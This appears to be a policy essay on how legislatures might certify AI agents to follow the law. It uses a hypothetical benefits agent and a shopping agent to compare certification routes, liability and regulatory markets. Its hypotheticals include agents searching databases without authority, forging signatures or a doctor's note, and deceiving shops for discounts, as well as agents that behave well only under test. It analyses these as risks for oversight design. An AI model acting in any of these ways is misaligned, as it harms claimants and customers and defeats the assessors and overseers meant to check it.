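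The FDA has a partial solution for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can include in its application a plan for future changes and how it will test them. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A benefits authority could similarly approve the provider's procedure for updating income limits and correcting formulas after a judgment, and require a new application only when the agent gains a new power or starts handling a new kind of claimant.

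Without something like this, the delays would be hard to defend. Suppose an agency receives 200,000 claims a year and the agent would cut the average wait by six weeks. If approval takes six months, 100,000 people wait an average of six weeks longer than necessary.

A review deadline helps applicants but can lead to unsafe approvals. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that medicines the FDA approved in the last two months before its deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The effect is still plausible, because an official with one week left can approve a file but doesn't have time to investigate a doubt about it. A better rule might let the authority pause the deadline once, provided it publishes the reason.

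Expertise is the other constraint. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that effective governance of AI agents requires deep technical knowledge and costly institutions that governments currently struggle to provide. But governments already know how to judge people who do the same work. The Department for Transport says the British agency that runs driving tests has worked with the vehicle approval agency to adapt the driving examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a benchmark of a driver good enough to train as an examiner. For benefits, the equivalent experts would be the people who review caseworkers' decisions and hear appeals. They know which mistakes recur and how officials justify them. An authority would still need engineers, but it might find these reviewers more easily than a notified body could.

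### A government that approves its own agents

The UK government usually has little to gain if a self-driving car approved by its Secretary of State breaks the law, but it does have something to gain if the benefits agent does. An agent that interprets the word "reasonably" harshly saves the treasury money, and a minister who wants recoveries to start early will think an agent that obeys is working well. Under an approval regime, the government would therefore have to reject the agents that are most obedient to it.

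Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that the danger exists even when a government is not openly lawless. From 2015 to 2019, the welfare agency raised debts against hundreds of thousands of people by averaging their yearly income over two-week periods and treating the difference from what they had reported as an overpayment. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the responsible department's lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method was not lawful without a change in legislation. The proposal that went to ministers did not disclose this advice. If the same department had also been in charge of approving the software, it would presumably have treated the averaging formula's results as correct in every test and approved it.

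The test results could themselves help someone misuse the agent. An authority that plays the unlawful manager in 3,000 scripts will learn which orders the agent refuses and which wordings get past it. The authority must be able to withhold these results from the agency and from ministers, while giving the provider enough detail to fix the faults.

A body that ministers do not control could make the decision instead. Courts are the most independent option, and EU law already involves them when police want to use live facial recognition, but judges are poorly equipped to run thousands of tests. A data protection authority has technical staff and some independence from government, but it knows only one part of the law that the agent must follow. An audit office is used to criticising ministries and usually reports to parliament, but its officials may be uneasy about approving a system they will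 later have to audit. A new commission could combine the skills of all these bodies, but it would take a long time to set up and the government would control its budget.

The best choice among these will vary by country, and the safeguards around the body probably matter more than its name. Its head should have a fixed term, and the body should have a multi-year budget. It should publish every approval with the legal interpretation it relies on, so that a lawyer at an advice charity could at least see a formula like Robodebt's before the first letter went out.

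An independent approval body is still not enough, because the agency controls the agent after approval. A ministry could get a careful agent approved and then change its instructions or replace its underlying model. The approval body would therefore need to verify which version is running, and it should receive the log of refused orders directly, not through the managers who gave those orders.

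## What a certificate is worth when the agent breaks the law

Suppose that in March 2029 the benefits agent recovers an average of €600 each from 2,000 claimants before their appeal periods have ended. A manager has backdated the decision letters, and the agent relies on the false dates although its own log shows when it sent them. In 300 of the cases it also looks up the claimant's income in a database it has no authority to search. The legislature has by then extended notified-body review to welfare agents, so this agent has a certificate. The assessor tested it on dozens of unlawful orders, but none involved backdated letters.

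### Reporting and correcting the fault

The agency learns that the agent has broken the law when an advice charity phones. Under the AI Act, an agency with reason to think the agent endangers people's rights must stop using it and tell the provider and the market surveillance authority. The provider must then report any "serious incident". *Article 73*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, gives the deadline as 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The deadline is ten days if somebody has died, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that affects people in several countries.

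The reporting duty may not cover most of the 2,000 cases. It applies to serious incidents, which are deaths, serious harm to health, property, infrastructure or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The 300 database searches probably qualify, because they breach EU data protection law. The early recoveries breached a national law on appeals, so a provider could argue that they don't count. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early warning system that helps authorities spot harmful patterns. To serve that purpose under a legality mandate, the duty would have to cover breaches of every law on the mandate's list.

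After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not change the agent in a way that could hide the cause. An engineer who releases a fix on the first evening could therefore break this rule. Disconnecting the agent from the payment service stops the recoveries and preserves the evidence.

If the provider also developed the underlying model, it reports to the AI Office. Under the European Union's July 2026 amendment, the AI Office passes the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. The claimants may live in a different country. The AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to preserve data and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. It can also end a case by making the company's promises to improve binding. Any fines go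 into the EU budget.

The market surveillance authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, it must evaluate the agent if it has sufficient reason to think the agent endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, with particular attention to vulnerable groups. If the agent breaches the Act, the authority orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. Recalling software means disabling it or taking it out of service. These steps could take up to about six weeks, not counting the evaluation, so it matters a great deal whether the agency stops the agent on the first day.

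The authority might find no breach of the Act, which does not require an agent to obey benefits law. But if a high-risk system complies with the Act and still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, *Article 82* of the Act requires the authority to order measures that remove the risk. The European Commission then reviews whether those measures are justified. A certificate therefore does not stop an authority from acting against an agent.

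The notified body decides separately whether to suspend the certificate. Under Article 44 of the Act, the body must suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate when a system no longer meets the requirements for high-risk systems, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets. If the agent still meets those requirements, the body has no ground for suspension. An agent that the authority has taken out of service under Article 82 could therefore still hold a valid certificate, and an agency in another country might rely on that certificate to buy it. A legality mandate should make a breach of a listed law a ground for suspension in itself and require the public register to show the suspension the same day.

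None of these steps gives anyone their €600 back.

### Who pays the claimants

The simplest claim is against the agency, which took the money unlawfully and has to refund it under national law. But some claimants will have lost more than €600. A direct debit may have failed, a landlord may have started eviction proceedings, or the worry may have made somebody ill. The table shows the main ways to claim.

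| Claim | Against whom | What it could cover | Effect of the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal or refund claim | The agency | The money taken | None |
| EU product liability | The provider | Medically recognised psychological harm and the losses it causes | Evidence, but no defence in itself |
| EU data protection law | The agency, sometimes the provider | Financial loss and distress caused by the 300 searches | Evidence, but no reduction in responsibility |
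| National liability law | The agency or the provider | Varies by country, and purely financial loss is often hard to claim from the provider | Usually evidence of reasonable care |

Product liability looks promising at first because the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless, and it counts software as a product. Its preamble (*Directive on liability for defective products*, 2024) adds that providers of AI systems should be treated as manufacturers. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed this date from 9 December.

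Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In June, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reported that many were making little progress. Delay matters because a claimant generally cannot rely on an EU directive directly against a private company.

The directive helps claimants prove their case. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the agent's logs and the tests behind its certificate. The court presumes a defect if the provider withholds that evidence, if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. It can also presume a defect or a causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove, for instance because the technology is complex. The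 provider can rebut each of these presumptions.

A certificate gives the provider little protection here. The directive provides a defence when a defect is "due to compliance of the product with legal requirements", but only if the law itself caused the defect. A provider could use this defence if a regulation required it to divide yearly income by twelve and that formula caused the harm. The provider in our example could not, because no law required its agent to accept the dates on backdated letters. Following a voluntary standard presumably would not be enough either. The provider also could not reduce what it owes an injured claimant by blaming the manager, because the directive rules out a reduction when somebody else's conduct contributed to the damage.

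But most of the claimants can't use the directive, so its presumptions don't help them. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data that isn't used professionally. According to its preamble, purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves make a manufacturer liable, and the €600 is a purely financial loss. If 20 of the 2,000 claimants developed a recognised illness such as depression, they could claim under the directive for treatment, lost earnings and, where national law allows it, suffering, but not for the €600, because the illness did not cause that loss.

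A national legislature cannot add financial loss to the list, because the directive prohibits member states from offering more or less protection than it does. The directive does leave room for liability on other grounds. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest extending developers' negligence liability to purely financial loss that an AI agent causes by acting unlawfully. A legality mandate could include a separate right to compensation of this kind, which in the benefits agent's case would be worth far more than a presumption of defect.

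The 300 people whose income the agent looked up can also seek compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which covers financial and non-financial damage. The EU's Court of Justice has held that claimants must show damage as well as a breach, but that the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. Courts therefore have to separate ordinary annoyance from real distress. Arpalı (2026), in *Judicial Uncertainties and Current Issues in the Compensation of Non Material Damages*, proposes a two-step standard of proof for claims of anxiety or loss of control over personal data. A claimant who can show months of sleeplessness would presumably have a better case than one who was only briefly irritated.

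The agency is more likely to be the defendant in such a claim because it decides why and how the agent uses the data. A provider that only processes data for the agency is liable if it breached a duty specific to processors or acted outside the agency's lawful instructions.

Another idea is to set money aside before anything goes wrong. Hernandez Delgado compares AI agents with Spanish investment funds, which have no legal personality but hold separate assets and can be sued. An agent could also have its own pool of money, and courts could order compensation from it. A pool of €2 million would easily cover repayment of the 2,000 claimants. The danger is that victims could recover only what the pool holds. If the agent had taken money from 20,000 people, they would also need a claim against the provider or the agency.

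### Whether certification should be a defence

Under Article 42(4) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, having its data processing certified does not reduce a company's responsibility for complying with the law or limit regulators' powers. A certificate can help the company demonstrate compliance, and regulators take it into account when they set a fine, but these benefits do not come at the expense of people the company has harmed.

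Some American proposals would go further and create a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. The best-known is California's Senate Bill 813, introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025. In an early version, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications, and a developer sued for personal injury or property damage could have used the certificate as a defence. The bill stalled in the Senate's appropriations committee in May 2025. The nonprofit Fathom, which supported it, has since promoted the approach under the name "independent verification organisations". Versions differ in how much protection they offer, so before citing one as a precedent, it is worth checking that it still contains the defence and has become law.

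Some related fields have safe harbours. Since 2018, Ohio has offered businesses a defence against some data-breach lawsuits if their security programme reasonably follows a recognised framework. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, protects companies from state penalties in some cases where they discover their own violation, for example through adversarial testing. Texas's approach seems better suited to agents because it gives companies a reason to keep looking for faults after release.

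Supporters of safe harbours have a reasonable case. Certification costs money, and a company that gains nothing from it may not seek it voluntarily. Juries may also judge a technical decision harshly because they know how badly it turned out. A clear rule lets a small provider estimate its risk and buy insurance, whereas what counts as "reasonable care" may be unclear until a court rules.

The defence would mostly cover violations that nobody tested for. Suppose there are 50 ways to make the agent recover money unlawfully, and without testing each would cause 100 unlawful recoveries a year, or 5,000 in total. The assessor tests 40 of them, and the provider then prevents 95% of those cases. That leaves 200 unlawful recoveries a year of the tested kinds and 1,000 of the untested kinds. Certification keeps 3,800 people a year from losing money, but five out of six of the remaining victims suffered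 a violation that the assessor never tested for, and a general safe harbour would block all their claims against the provider.

If a certificate gave a provider a full defence, the provider would gain from an agent that behaves well in the assessor's tests and would have little financial reason to care what it does afterwards. Hernandez Delgado warns that law-following AI could become a liability tool that rewards "the simulation, rather than the substance, of lawful behaviour". This matters less for a narrow duty, such as a limit on lead in toys, because a laboratory can test almost everything the duty covers. A duty to follow the law is too open-ended to test this thoroughly.

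The best argument for safe harbours, that they encourage providers to seek certification, also applies mainly when certification is voluntary. In the example, the defence might be justified if no provider would seek a certificate without it, because the 3,800 people who avoid a loss outnumber the 1,200 who can't sue. Under a legality mandate, the provider needs the certificate before it can sell the agent. The defence would then take away victims' claims without leading more providers to certify their agents, though it might keep a few nervous providers in the market.

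A legislature that still wants to offer protection could limit it to the tested rules and the tested version of the agent, and withdraw it from any provider that hid a failed test or ignored complaints. It could instead follow the GDPR and let certification reduce fines but not compensation. The GDPR approach seems better for the benefits agent, since a claimant has no say in which agent decides the claim and cannot insure against its mistakes.

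### Liability in place of certification

If a certificate can miss so much, a legislature might prefer to skip it and rely on lawsuits. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, participants in the 2025 workshop on law-following AI debated this at length. Some were optimistic about private companies because they thought courts could adapt the rule that makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, or the related law on corporate liability. They also noted that companies already face pressure from customers and existing law.

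The sceptics' main argument was that insurance could weaken the effect of liability. Most AI developers and deployers are likely to insure themselves, so the insurer pays when an agent causes harm. Liability then makes agents safer only if insurers can price the risk accurately or push their customers to reduce it. Cybersecurity insurance faces similar problems and does not seem to have improved security much. Insurers have started to sell policies specific to AI, but it is unclear whether they will collect enough data to do better. An insurer that had never seen an agent recover money unlawfully would find it hard to charge a careless provider more than a careful one.

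It can also seem unfair to hold a person fully responsible when an AI agent uses criminal means to carry out their innocent instruction. If a caseworker asks the agent to "clear the backlog" and it forges signatures, the caseworker has done little wrong.

These arguments leave the question open for private companies, but liability is a weaker check on AI agents working for the government. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate this with an American prison warden who forges a doctor's note to punish a prisoner. The prisoner misses his medicine and permanently loses some of his sight. He can sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay the damages on the warden's behalf. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner has nobody to sue, because the agent is not a "person" under the relevant statute, the state is immune, and the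 medical staff were deceived. Since no official is liable, the state also has no damages to pay on an official's behalf.

The example depends on American immunity rules. A European claimant could usually take the agency to court, but the agency would still have little incentive to obey the law. If only 400 of the 2,000 claimants demanded their money back, it would refund €240,000 and keep €960,000. Even if everyone claimed, it would only return money it had no right to, and taxpayers would cover any compensation. In 2025, ten years after Australia's Robodebt scheme began, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Payments that late are unlikely to deter an official who wants to report high recoveries this year.

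A legislature can improve on this in two ways, though neither prevents the harm. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the US Congress could let people sue the federal government directly, without the usual immunities, for harm caused by its lawless agents. For the benefits agent, the legislature could also require the agency to refund everyone affected without waiting for claims. The agent's log contains all 2,000 names, so the agency could do this within days.

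### Making the agent's decisions void

A government that can afford to pay damages may care more about whether its decisions are valid. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that Congress could void any official action taken by an AI agent, or "substantially traceable" to one, unless somebody had shown before deployment that the agent was law-following. They build on existing rules under which a person can escape a contract that someone else obtained by fraud, and American courts set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or unlawful.

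In an ordinary appeal, each of the 2,000 claimants must show that the agency recovered the money too early. Under the proposed voidness rule, they would only need to show that an agent made the decision and that the agent was not properly certified. One ruling on the certificate could decide every case, so an agency that deployed an uncertified agent would risk losing a whole year of recoveries, which is a stronger deterrent than a few hundred refunds.

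Voiding an uncertified agent's decisions would also affect people the agent had helped. If the agent had awarded housing benefit to 50,000 families, those awards would be void, and the agency might ask for the money back. A drafter could avoid this by letting only the affected person challenge a decision, so that families keep correct awards and claimants can overturn decisions to recover money from them. Challenges would also need a time limit, or the agency could never close its accounts.

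People will argue over what "substantially traceable" means. An agency could have a caseworker sign each of the agent's decisions and claim that a human made them. A court would need to look at what the caseworker did, since somebody who approved 400 recoveries in an afternoon can't have examined many.

In our example, the rule would not help the claimants because the agent had a certificate, so they would have to rely on ordinary appeals. Certification would also protect thousands of the agency's decisions from challenge at once, giving the agency a strong reason to favour a lenient assessor. The statute should therefore let a court disregard the certificate if the provider obtained it with false information or the agency deployed a different version. It should also state what happens to earlier decisions when an assessor withdraws a certificate. Voiding them all would punish an agency that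 relied on the certificate in good faith, but upholding them all would leave claimants to appeal one by one. A fair compromise might be for the agency to recheck every decision of the affected kind at its own expense and pause collection until it finishes.

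## Choosing a route for a given agent and a given set of laws

If appeals, refunds and lawsuits worked well after an agent broke the law, a legislature could check agents lightly beforehand. But how well these remedies work varies from one law to another, even for the same agent. A legislator should therefore choose a route for each law on the mandate's list, then check whether the choices are compatible.

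### Five questions

1. How grave is a violation, and can anyone undo it? If the benefits agent sends a letter in the wrong format, the agency can send another. A refund restores €600, but not the flat a family lost while it waited. If violations are minor and easy to reverse, self-assessment is enough and the legislator can stop here.
2. Would sanctions afterwards change anyone's behaviour? They work when victims notice the harm, can prove who caused it and can sue somebody with money. In that case self-assessment may be enough even for fairly serious violations. Otherwise, somebody other than the provider should examine the agent before it starts work.
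3. How checkable is the duty? If two competent assessors would usually reach the same verdict, a notified body can do the work. If they would disagree about what the law means, a public authority is the better choice, because it can settle on a reading that stands until a court rejects it.
4. Do competent assessors exist? If nobody can yet judge how an agent handles disability claims, people should keep deciding those claims until somebody can.
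5. What does delay cost, and who pays? A long wait is a reason to approve the agent in stages or to authorise routine updates in advance. It justifies a lighter route only if those measures fail.

The first two questions determine whether anyone besides the provider needs to assess the agent, the third determines who, and the last two determine whether that choice is practical. A legislator who considered delay first would nearly always choose self-assessment, because it is always the fastest route.

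| | Self-assessment | Notified body | Government pre-approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Minor, reversible harm | Serious harm that money mostly repairs | Irreversible harm or coercive state power |
| Later sanctions | Have to work | Can be patchy | Can be weak |
| Checkability | Good for clear rules, but the provider may read vague ones leniently | Good for clear rules, poor for vague ones | Can settle vague rules, unless the government gains from one reading |
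| Assessors | The provider's own staff | Few for AI, and hardly any with benefits lawyers | Few engineers, but experienced reviewers of officials' decisions |
| Delay | Usually shortest | Over a year for most medical devices | Depends on staff and deadlines |

### A cost model with invented figures

The answers can conflict, for instance when a violation would be grave but review is slow and unreliable. A simple model shows how the conflict plays out. For each agent that a provider wants to deploy:

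Expected cost = p(1 − s)H + (1 − p)fB + C

Here p is the share of agents that are not law-following, s is the share of those that the assessment catches, and H is the harm if it misses one. The second term covers law-following agents, where f is the rate at which the assessor wrongly refuses them and B is the benefit society loses when one is refused. C covers fees and delay.

All the figures below are invented. They are based on one agent in ten not being law-following (p = 0.1) and a wrongful refusal costing €2 million. The last three columns give the expected cost, in millions of euros, for three levels of harm.

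| Route | s | f | C | H = €10m | H = €50m | H = €150m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | 0.3 | 0 | €0.04m | 0.74 | 3.54 | 10.54 |
| Notified body | 0.6 | 0.05 | €0.8m | 1.29 | 2.89 | 6.89 |
| Government | 0.7 | 0.1 | €1.7m | 2.18 | 3.38 | 6.38 |

In millions of euros, self-assessment costs 0.07H + 0.04, a notified body costs 0.04H + 0.89, and government pre-approval costs 0.03H + 1.88. Self-assessment is therefore cheapest when H is below about €28 million, a notified body is cheapest between there and €99 million, and government pre-approval is cheapest above €99 million.

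Vague criteria change this result considerably. If the notified body catches only 40% of bad agents because it has no authority to reject the provider's reading of the law, it is never the cheapest route, and government pre-approval overtakes self-assessment at about €46 million. But if the government shares the provider's interest in a lenient reading, its catch rate may also fall to 40%. Government pre-approval is then never the cheapest route, because an approval authority that cannot contradict the ministry adds cost and delay without catching more bad agents than the notified body does. The notified body overtakes self-assessment only at about €85 million.

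The thresholds also depend heavily on p, which nobody has measured. If only one agent in fifty is not law-following, the notified body becomes worthwhile at about €143 million and the government at about €499 million. A legislator should probably try several values of p and distrust any choice that is justified under only one of them.

The model adds up euros regardless of who loses them, although €600 matters more to a family on benefits than to the treasury. It treats agents as separate cases, although several may run on the same underlying AI model and fail in the same way in the same week. It also leaves out deterrence, since a provider that expects a hard test may build a better agent, which would lower p before any examination.

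Other omissions make outside review look better than it is. An agent that behaves well only under test would lower the real value of s, and the assessor might never find out. C also covers only one review, but Hernandez Delgado suggests that any material retraining or jump in capability could trigger another. If the provider retrained its agent four times a year and paid in full each time, the notified body would be worthwhile only at roughly €100 million.

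Finally, the model assumes that the assessment is the last chance to prevent harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would check each action against the law in force at that moment, link every registered agent to a responsible person, and be able to withdraw an agent's authority. If this worked, it would reduce H under all three routes and make the lighter ones easier to defend. The paper lists empirical validation among its open questions, so a legislator shouldn't count on the system yet.

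### Different routes for different laws

The agency could reserve expensive review for the requirements where it adds most. The provider could assess the format of the benefits agent's letters, a notified body could test whether the agent complies with the ban on early recovery, and a public authority could decide what "should reasonably have noticed" means.

It also creates two practical problems. First, the agent has to wait for the slowest review, unless the legislature lets it begin with tasks for which it has already passed the relevant reviews. Second, the laws interact. To judge hardship properly, the agent may need income data that data protection law prevents it from consulting. One assessor might approve its hardship decisions and another its data use, though the agent could make those decisions properly only by breaking data protection law. Somebody therefore has to test the whole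 agent on complete claims, and one body has to answer for the combined result. The assessors could at least share one simulated agency, so that the provider doesn't pay for three.

### Self-assessment with a government veto

A lighter combination lets the provider assess its own agent, file the results and start after, say, 30 days unless a public authority objects. Similarly, the AI Act already lets a new notified body begin work if it is accredited and nobody objects within two weeks. Illinois has adopted the filing requirement without the power to object. Its new AI safety law bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

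The weakness of a veto is that silence counts as approval. An authority with six specialists might read a quarter of the files closely and let the rest through. If it picked that quarter at random, the expected cost would be a weighted average of the expected costs of self-assessment and full pre-approval. That average can't be lower than both, so in the model a random veto never has the lowest expected cost.

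The veto becomes useful when the authority can tell which files deserve attention. If, with the invented figures, the quarter of files it examines contains half of the agents that are not law-following, the veto is the cheapest route for harms between about €23 million and €40 million. A provider's history of complaints, a new power to take money or an unusually short test report would be reasonable grounds for selecting a file. Random checks are still useful for a reason outside the model, which is that a provider that can't predict them has a reason to be honest in every file.

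### Licensed private regulators

In a regulatory market, the state sets the outcome it wants and private regulators compete over how to achieve it. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) set out the idea, and *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) develops it. Every AI company would have to buy regulatory services from a licensed private regulator, but could choose which one and switch. The regulator would write technical requirements, monitor its clients and, with government authorisation, fine them.

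A regulator would keep its licence only if it achieved results the government had set, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. By contrast, in the notified-body system the state mainly looks at an assessor's staff, independence and procedures. For benefits agents, the government could set a maximum rate of early recoveries and audit a random sample of decisions from all the agents one regulator supervises.

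Hadfield and Clark support this design because they think governments are poor at developing new technology, while AI companies develop safety tests to meet corporate goals. In a market for regulation, independent firms would earn money by inventing better tests. Hadfield and Clark also object to leaving contested questions such as discrimination to private standards committees, and want public bodies to set the goals.

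Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to compete on price and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, because a regulator that missed the government's targets would lose its licence. This works only if the government can measure the result. It can count early recoveries from payment records, but it can't easily count wrong judgements about what a claimant should have noticed. A regulator could therefore attract clients by being lenient about those judgements. Leniency towards paying clients made pollution audits in Gujarat unreliable in the same way.

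The market also needs enough regulators to keep working if the government closes one. Hadfield and Clark suggest limiting each regulator's market share if necessary. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models such markets, raises the question of whether start-ups in this business would survive or be bought by AI companies. A single country might have four providers of benefits agents, which is hardly enough business for one regulator. Hadfield and Clark's answer is a global market in which each country licenses the regulators it trusts. This could work for face recognition, where accuracy across demographic groups matters everywhere, but it would hardly work for benefits law, which each country writes for itself. Hadfield and Clark do not claim that their proposal suits every use of AI.

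American states have adopted parts of the design. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, DLA Piper reports. But the audit covers compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks, and developers write those frameworks themselves. Developers may also redact the audit report, and no state body has an explicit right to see the full version.

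California has done roughly the reverse. Its Senate Bill 813, which had stalled in 2025, became law on 9 September 2026. The state will designate "independent verification organisations", but no company has to use one. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a company may pay its own assessor at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The final law no longer makes certification a defence, and an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit.

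Illinois therefore requires audits but does not license auditors. California designates auditors, but no one has to hire them. Neither state has set outcomes that auditors must achieve to stay in business, which is how the proposal is meant to keep them honest.

### Outside assessors and agency decisions

The United States has longer experience with a mixed system for cloud computing, including cloud-based AI. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews the security of services that federal agencies use. An independent assessor tests each service, FedRAMP decides whether to certify it, and each agency then decides whether to use it.

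FedRAMP changed this division of work in 2026. On the path where FedRAMP itself decides on certification, assessors verify the provider's security practices but no longer recommend for or against certification, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*. Assessors must also stop enforcing "ghost rules", requirements that FedRAMP has never written down. On the older path, where an agency sponsors the service, assessors still make recommendations. All parties must follow the new rules from January 2027.

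The U.S. Code tells agencies to presume that the security assessment behind a FedRAMP approval is adequate. But agencies remain responsible for their own security and may add requirements if they can demonstrate a need. Each must still complete its own "Authorization to Operate". Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that FedRAMP now calls its own decision a "certification" so that nobody confuses the two. Congress has scheduled these provisions for repeal in December 2027.

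A legality mandate could copy this separation. One set of tests would serve every agency that bought the benefits agent, and each agency would then check its own settings, databases and letter templates. The process need not be slow. Will (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* that by 3 November the AI company Perplexity had become the first to complete the full new process for services of roughly moderate sensitivity. FedRAMP had opened applications for that class nine weeks earlier.

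A ProPublica investigation shows how the older system failed. In 2020 FedRAMP began reviewing GCC High, a set of Microsoft cloud services for sensitive government data, and asked for diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted data in transit. Reviewers never received the detail they wanted. Two assessment firms that Microsoft had hired and paid told FedRAMP privately that they could not get the information they needed. Both recommended the product anyway, according to ProPublica.

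Agencies could use GCC High during the review, and it spread through the government for almost five years. In late 2024 FedRAMP approved it with a warning to buyers, largely because so many agencies already depended on it. Microsoft says it supplied comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. Even if that is true, the reviewers approved a product whose security they could not assess.

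For the benefits agent, the lesson about early use is probably the most important. If the agency may run the agent during the review, it will redeploy or dismiss the caseworkers, and after two years nobody will dare switch the agent off. The law should allow only limited trials before the decision, with staff still able to do the work. It also needs to fund the reviewers. FedRAMP had about two dozen employees and a yearly budget of $10 million when ProPublica investigated.

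A legality mandate can copy only part of the approval process for cloud services, because agencies' incentives differ. An agency that approves an insecure cloud service may lose its own data, so it has some reason to be careful, whereas one that approves an unlawful benefits agent may collect more money. The agency should therefore be able to add restrictions or reject the agent, but never to override a refusal by the certifying authority.

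### The benefits agent

The answers to the first two questions favor outside review, because some of the harm is hard to reverse and later sanctions do little to deter a public agency.

Some of the agent's duties are easier to check than others. Payment dates and logs are enough to establish whether it met the clear ones, but not whether a claimant should have noticed an overpayment. Engineers can test the clear duties and appeal reviewers can judge questions like the overpayment one, but the two groups do not yet work together.

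The harm depends mainly on scale. Recovering €600 too early from 2,000 people would cost them €1.2 million, and on the invented figures self-assessment would be the cheapest route. If a lenient reading of "reasonably" led to 50,000 unlawful recoveries a year and a court stopped it after two years, claimants would have lost €60 million. Government pre-approval is then cheapest, but only if the authority is willing to reject that reading. If the authority catches no more than a notified body does, self-assessment is cheapest again, at about €4.2 million against €4.5 million for the notified body.

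The best choice is therefore to combine routes. An independent public authority assigns and pays outside assessors to test the clear rules. The authority itself writes the tests for illegal orders, decides whether the provider's reading of vague terms is acceptable, and grants permission. The agency then checks its own configuration. The provider keeps running its nightly tests and can correct an income limit without a new application.

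Delay is a serious drawback here, and the legislature can reduce it by approving tasks in stages. The agent could first award claims that clearly qualify, while caseworkers handle refusals and recoveries. Most claimants would get faster decisions months before the authority had finished with the hardest questions. The law should bar the agency from reclaiming overpayments caused by the agent's own errors during this stage.

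### A private shopping agent

Suppose a company sells a shopping agent that compares prices, places orders and pays from the customer's account. The agent might copy a website that prohibits copying, pretend that its user is a student to get a discount, or buy a knife for a 14-year-old.

Most of these violations are minor, and a shop can cancel an order. Sanctions also work better than they do for the benefits agent, because retailers have lawyers, customers can dispute a payment and the provider has no state immunity. But sanctions work poorly when each victim loses €2, so a consumer authority or a collective lawsuit would have to deal with many small losses together. The provider can test the clear rules itself, for example by having a simulated user ask for the student discount. It may also release an update every week, which makes a year-long review difficult.

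Self-assessment is the sensible default, together with the disclosure duty that O'Keefe and colleagues suggest as a lighter option for private agents. If a fault costs five million customers €2 each, the harm is €10 million, well inside the range where self-assessment is cheapest. With 20 million customers, the harm is €40 million, and the original figures would favour a notified body. But wrongly keeping such a popular product off the market would also cost more. If that loss were €20 million instead of €2 million, a notified body would be worthwhile only if the harm exceeded about €55 million.

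Knives, medicines and other restricted goods need separate treatment because they can cause injuries that a refund does not undo. Checks by the shop and the payment service are better first safeguards than a certificate. The shop can verify the buyer's age before it accepts the order, and the payment service can block certain categories of goods for a child's account. Where the agent itself handles the age check, a notified body could test that one function without reviewing the rest of the agent.

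O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that government agents could refuse to deal with other agents unless they have an ID showing a minimum score on a law-following benchmark. Shops could set the same condition without any new licensing law. For example, an online pharmacy might require an independent certificate, while a bookshop might accept any agent that can pay.
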